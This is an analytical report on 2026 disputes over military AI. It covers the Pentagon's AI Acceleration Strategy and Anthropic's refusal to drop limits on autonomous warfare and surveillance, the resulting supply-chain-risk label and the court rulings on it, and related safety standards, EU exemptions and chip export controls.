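Some of the strongest criticism came from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The Center also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he considered current models low-risk.

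By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. Digital Market Reports quoted him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism is hard to dismiss because he had helped produce the documents outsiders use to judge the company. But he left soon after OpenAI shelved a model on safety grounds, so its safety staff evidently had some power.

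On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an essay urging employees who put safety first to quit. If many skilled employees left, the companies would find it harder to build new models and might have to bargain with those who stayed. But if only the most cautious left, the companies would keep most of their researchers and lose the people most likely to argue for a delay.

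Leung predicted in 2019 that AI researchers would lose influence over their employers unless they became a coordinated political force. The biologists who met at Asilomar could halt their own experiments because they ran the laboratories, whereas an AI researcher who resigns leaves the models, computers and test results behind. Researchers who stayed have had some success by acting together. Many Anthropic employees and some senior leaders signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development, and the company publicly backed the idea soon afterwards.

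## The military as a customer for commercial AI

In 2018, employee protests led Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google had supplied some of the software. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

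The Pentagon found other suppliers for Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge about weapons. That summer the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all of which had built their models mainly for civilians. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The first model on the platform was Google's. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, the news site Nextgov reported.

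This spin-on spared the Pentagon the expense of developing its own frontier models, but the models came with their makers' rules.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026, usually called the AI Acceleration Strategy. (The administration now calls the Pentagon the Department of War.) In the memorandum, which the Department of War (2026) addressed to its senior leaders, Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered officials to:

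- make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release
- put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, which meant by early July
- set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into statute
- review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI

Whether speed is worth the risk depends on what the AI is for. If a chatbot on GenAI.mil misreads a travel policy, somebody can correct it. But the strategy also covers AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a mistake could kill the wrong people. Hegseth applied the same judgement to both and gave no estimate of either risk.

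He also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate where they cause delays. The public text requires measurements of speed, usage and effect on missions, but not of errors or accidents. The strategy's classified annexes may contain more.

### The two refused uses

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the company had built a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security work. Its terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

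In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written to address the surveillance AI made possible. The first is an engineering argument, and Anthropic knew more about Claude's failures than the Pentagon did, but a company has no special authority on the second, which is about what the law should be.

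The restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, even though the second implied that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

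### The label and the war with Iran

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Less than 24 hours later, the military reportedly used Claude as it began operations against Iran (Sullivan, 2026, *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*). Fox News reported that the military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says humans make the final decisions, but that does not establish what Claude did. The phase-out period allowed the Pentagon to keep using Claude, but using it at the start of a war is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was too dangerous to keep.

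Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the label, emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had applied the two labels under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled on the first label on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the second on 25 September, by two votes to one.

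| | District court | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Risk it covers** | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| **Did Anthropic fit?** | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| **Advance notice** | The government denied Anthropic a hearing it was entitled to | Any error was harmless, because Anthropic was able to respond later |
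| **Free speech** | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | Anthropic won on most claims | The label stands |

The rulings are partly compatible. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Neither court can overrule the other, because appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit.

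The two courts differ more sharply on why the Pentagon acted. Judge Lin relied on officials' statements and actions at the time, including Hegseth's accusation of "arrogance" and Michael's friendly email. The government had also conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, and it based that mainly on the company's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the Pentagon's account that the contract term was essential.

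Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against doing any business with Anthropic, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Together the rulings seem to let defence contractors use Claude for unrelated work, but not in the Pentagon's information systems.

The technical argument in the case was about updates. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once it was deployed. The D.C. Circuit replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber". This is a reasonable concern for a customer that wants every new model within 30 days. But cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before deploying it, and Lin found nothing in the record explaining why those tests would miss sabotage.

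Under the majority's reading, any developer could also count as manipulating a product, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic could face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being treated as a national security risk.

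Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the government, but the concern is reasonable, because a commander needs to know in advance whether a system will work. The Pentagon could have addressed it by ending the contract, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, and Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

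### Since the rulings

In March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by early September. On 11 September it was still preparing to move the last of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive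 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Other parts of the government never fully stopped working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed several agencies on Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

### What other developers accepted

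OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the wording OpenAI published allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes. It barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. This clause added little, because Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not require a person to approve every shot.

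OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor that had just replaced his company. Safeguards that OpenAI operates itself could restrain the military more than a clause Anthropic could not enforce.

By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Under his strategy, those suppliers' contracts should all have contained the "any lawful use" clause by July. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they did, because the contracts are not routinely public. The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's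 dealings with the four developers, according to Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity to support Anthropic. Unlike the Maven protest, the brief did not stop their employers from working with the Pentagon. Google lost one contract by refusing in 2018, but by 2026 a developer that refused also risked losing business with other military contractors.

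### Missing restraints

Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, argues that armed forces lack most of what makes companies cautious about new technology. A hospital may harm patients and face lawsuits if it adopts AI too early, but an army may lose a war by waiting too long, so commanders have reason to accept tools they do not fully understand. Hegseth has added to that pressure by threatening the funding of exercises that do not use AI.

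The harm from mistakes also falls largely on others. Taxpayers pay for failed projects, and civilians may die when a targeting system is wrong. Sullivan argues that even accurate AI can increase civilian deaths. He reports that AI tools helped Israeli forces identify 100 targets a day in Gaza, compared with 50 per year previously. The law of war requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each strike, but it doesn't limit the total harm across strikes. In a hypothetical case where each strike is lawful and kills one civilian on average, increasing the number of strikes from 50 to 5,000 would lawfully raise civilian deaths by the same amount.

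Sullivan's third point is secrecy. A judge will probably notice if a chatbot invents a legal case, but there may be nobody able to check a false identification on a battlefield, and the relevant records are often classified. He cites research that attributed about half of the civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, long before armies had today's AI. Human error is therefore a serious problem too, and better AI might reduce it, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether it had.

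Sullivan overstates the difference between companies and armed forces in who suffers from their failures. Companies also harm strangers, as when Uber's test car killed a pedestrian, and armed forces also suffer from their own mistakes, as when Patriot crews killed allied airmen. His example from Ukraine, where foreign manufacturers test weapons at the front through a government-backed programme, has the same problem. He notes that Ukrainian soldiers suffer when the weapons fail, but those soldiers belong to the armed forces that agreed to the tests.

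He is more persuasive on secrecy, although buying from companies may make military AI slightly less secret. Anthropic had the money and the motive to sue, and its lawsuit put Michael's memorandum and emails into a public ruling. A government laboratory with the same doubts about autonomous weapons would probably have kept them inside the department.

Sullivan wants lawyers involved while engineers are still designing a system, and stronger reviews before anyone uses it. Hegseth's strategy could weaken such reviews.

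### Who decides how safe is safe enough

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) puts more of the blame on AI developers. It argues that defence and other safety-critical fields already have demanding methods, such as those in MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, and that developers are replacing them with weaker ones of their own. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry.

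Their main example of the older approach is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped build the first atomic bombs and later developed methods of risk analysis. In Starr's view, engineers estimate how likely a technology is to hurt people, and society decides through its political institutions how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people and a design target of one per 100 million. In a country of 340 million people, the limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target three or four.

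Khlaaf and Myers West think AI developers now use their own safety frameworks to decide both which dangers to test for and what result is tolerable. Developers have also borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from older fields while loosening what they mean. A traditional safety case covers one system in a particular use, but a general-purpose model has no single use, so a developer's claim that its model is "safe" is little evidence that it can tell a truck from a missile launcher. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a benchmark for military AI, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

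The main weakness of this account is that it idealises the older standards. MIL-STD-882 lets a senior defence official accept a high risk without asking the public, and the probabilities behind the decision are often guesses. The events of 2026 do not quite fit the account either. The strategy that ranked speed above alignment came from the defence secretary, a political appointee in an elected government, and the developer in the dispute wanted tighter limits than its customer.

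But neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon proposed a standard that outsiders could use to settle their dispute. Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon said it would obey the law. A safety engineer would have asked how often Claude misidentifies a target under given conditions, and what error rate the department would accept. Whoever is to blame for that omission, it supports Khlaaf and Myers West's central complaint.

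### The Pentagon's own principles

The Pentagon had worked on responsible AI for years before Hegseth's strategy. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles, after an advisory board had spent more than a year consulting experts and the public. Military AI should be:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgement and remain answerable for the system.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
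- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology, and its methods and data are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** it has defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

These principles came more than three years before the first safety framework from an AI developer. They also cover whether a system suits a specific job, which the developers' frameworks largely leave out. The requirement for defined uses addresses part of Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was essentially that Claude did not meet that requirement. Ariel Conn had good reason to count such work among the strongest efforts on responsible AI.

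However, the principles are department policy, and a new secretary can change how officials apply them. Hegseth did not repeal them, but he told officials to align all existing AI guidance with his strategy, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The Barrier Removal Board can also waive the principles, because they are not in statute. The armed forces may therefore have written some of the best rules for using AI without being firmly bound by them.

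### Expertise and control

The more an outside supplier knows that a government does not, the more useful the supplier is and the harder it is to control. Political scientists call this the governor's dilemma. The government can keep control by doing the work itself, but then it gets only what its own staff can produce. It can instead hire the best company and supervise it closely, but officials who do not understand the work may supervise it badly.

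The Pentagon has tried to avoid depending on a single AI developer. It signed with four at once, so that one refusal would not leave it without a model. Hegseth's strategy calls for systems with standard connections, which would let another company replace a component without the main contractor's help. Removing Claude took months, which suggests that such replacement is not yet easy.

The supply-chain label was a much blunter method, and it let the government threaten far more business than it bought. Anthropic's own contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, too little to give the Pentagon much power over a company of its size. But Anthropic estimated that the measures together would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because military contractors and their partners might leave too. The government had no comparable power over the buyers of secure computers or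 Clipper chips.

In the 1960s the Air Force used its power as a customer to make missile builders adopt a safety programme, whereas in 2026 the Pentagon used its power to make a supplier give up two restrictions. Punishing a supplier for such restrictions, whatever their merits, could harm safety. Developers know most about where their models fail, and a developer that expects trouble for saying a model is unfit for a task has a reason to share less of what it knows.

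### Exemptions and export controls

Governments also influence military AI by exempting it from civilian law. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. If a company sells the same system to hospitals, the Act still applies to that civilian use. EU countries defended the exemption by arguing that national security is their own responsibility, but the Act sets no alternative rules for the systems it exempts.

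The United States has concentrated on keeping the technology from rivals. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of the chips used to train large AI models. One test multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation, and set a limit of 4,800. Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. The first version of the rule covered only chips that also had a fast connection to other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version with the same computing power and a slower connection. The government restricted that version too a year later.

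The US has since loosened its chip export controls in some respects. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, whose performance score is more than three times the old limit, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Commercial and security aims had conflicted in the same way over encryption. Chip controls may slow a rival's progress, but they do not make AI safer to use.

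China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.
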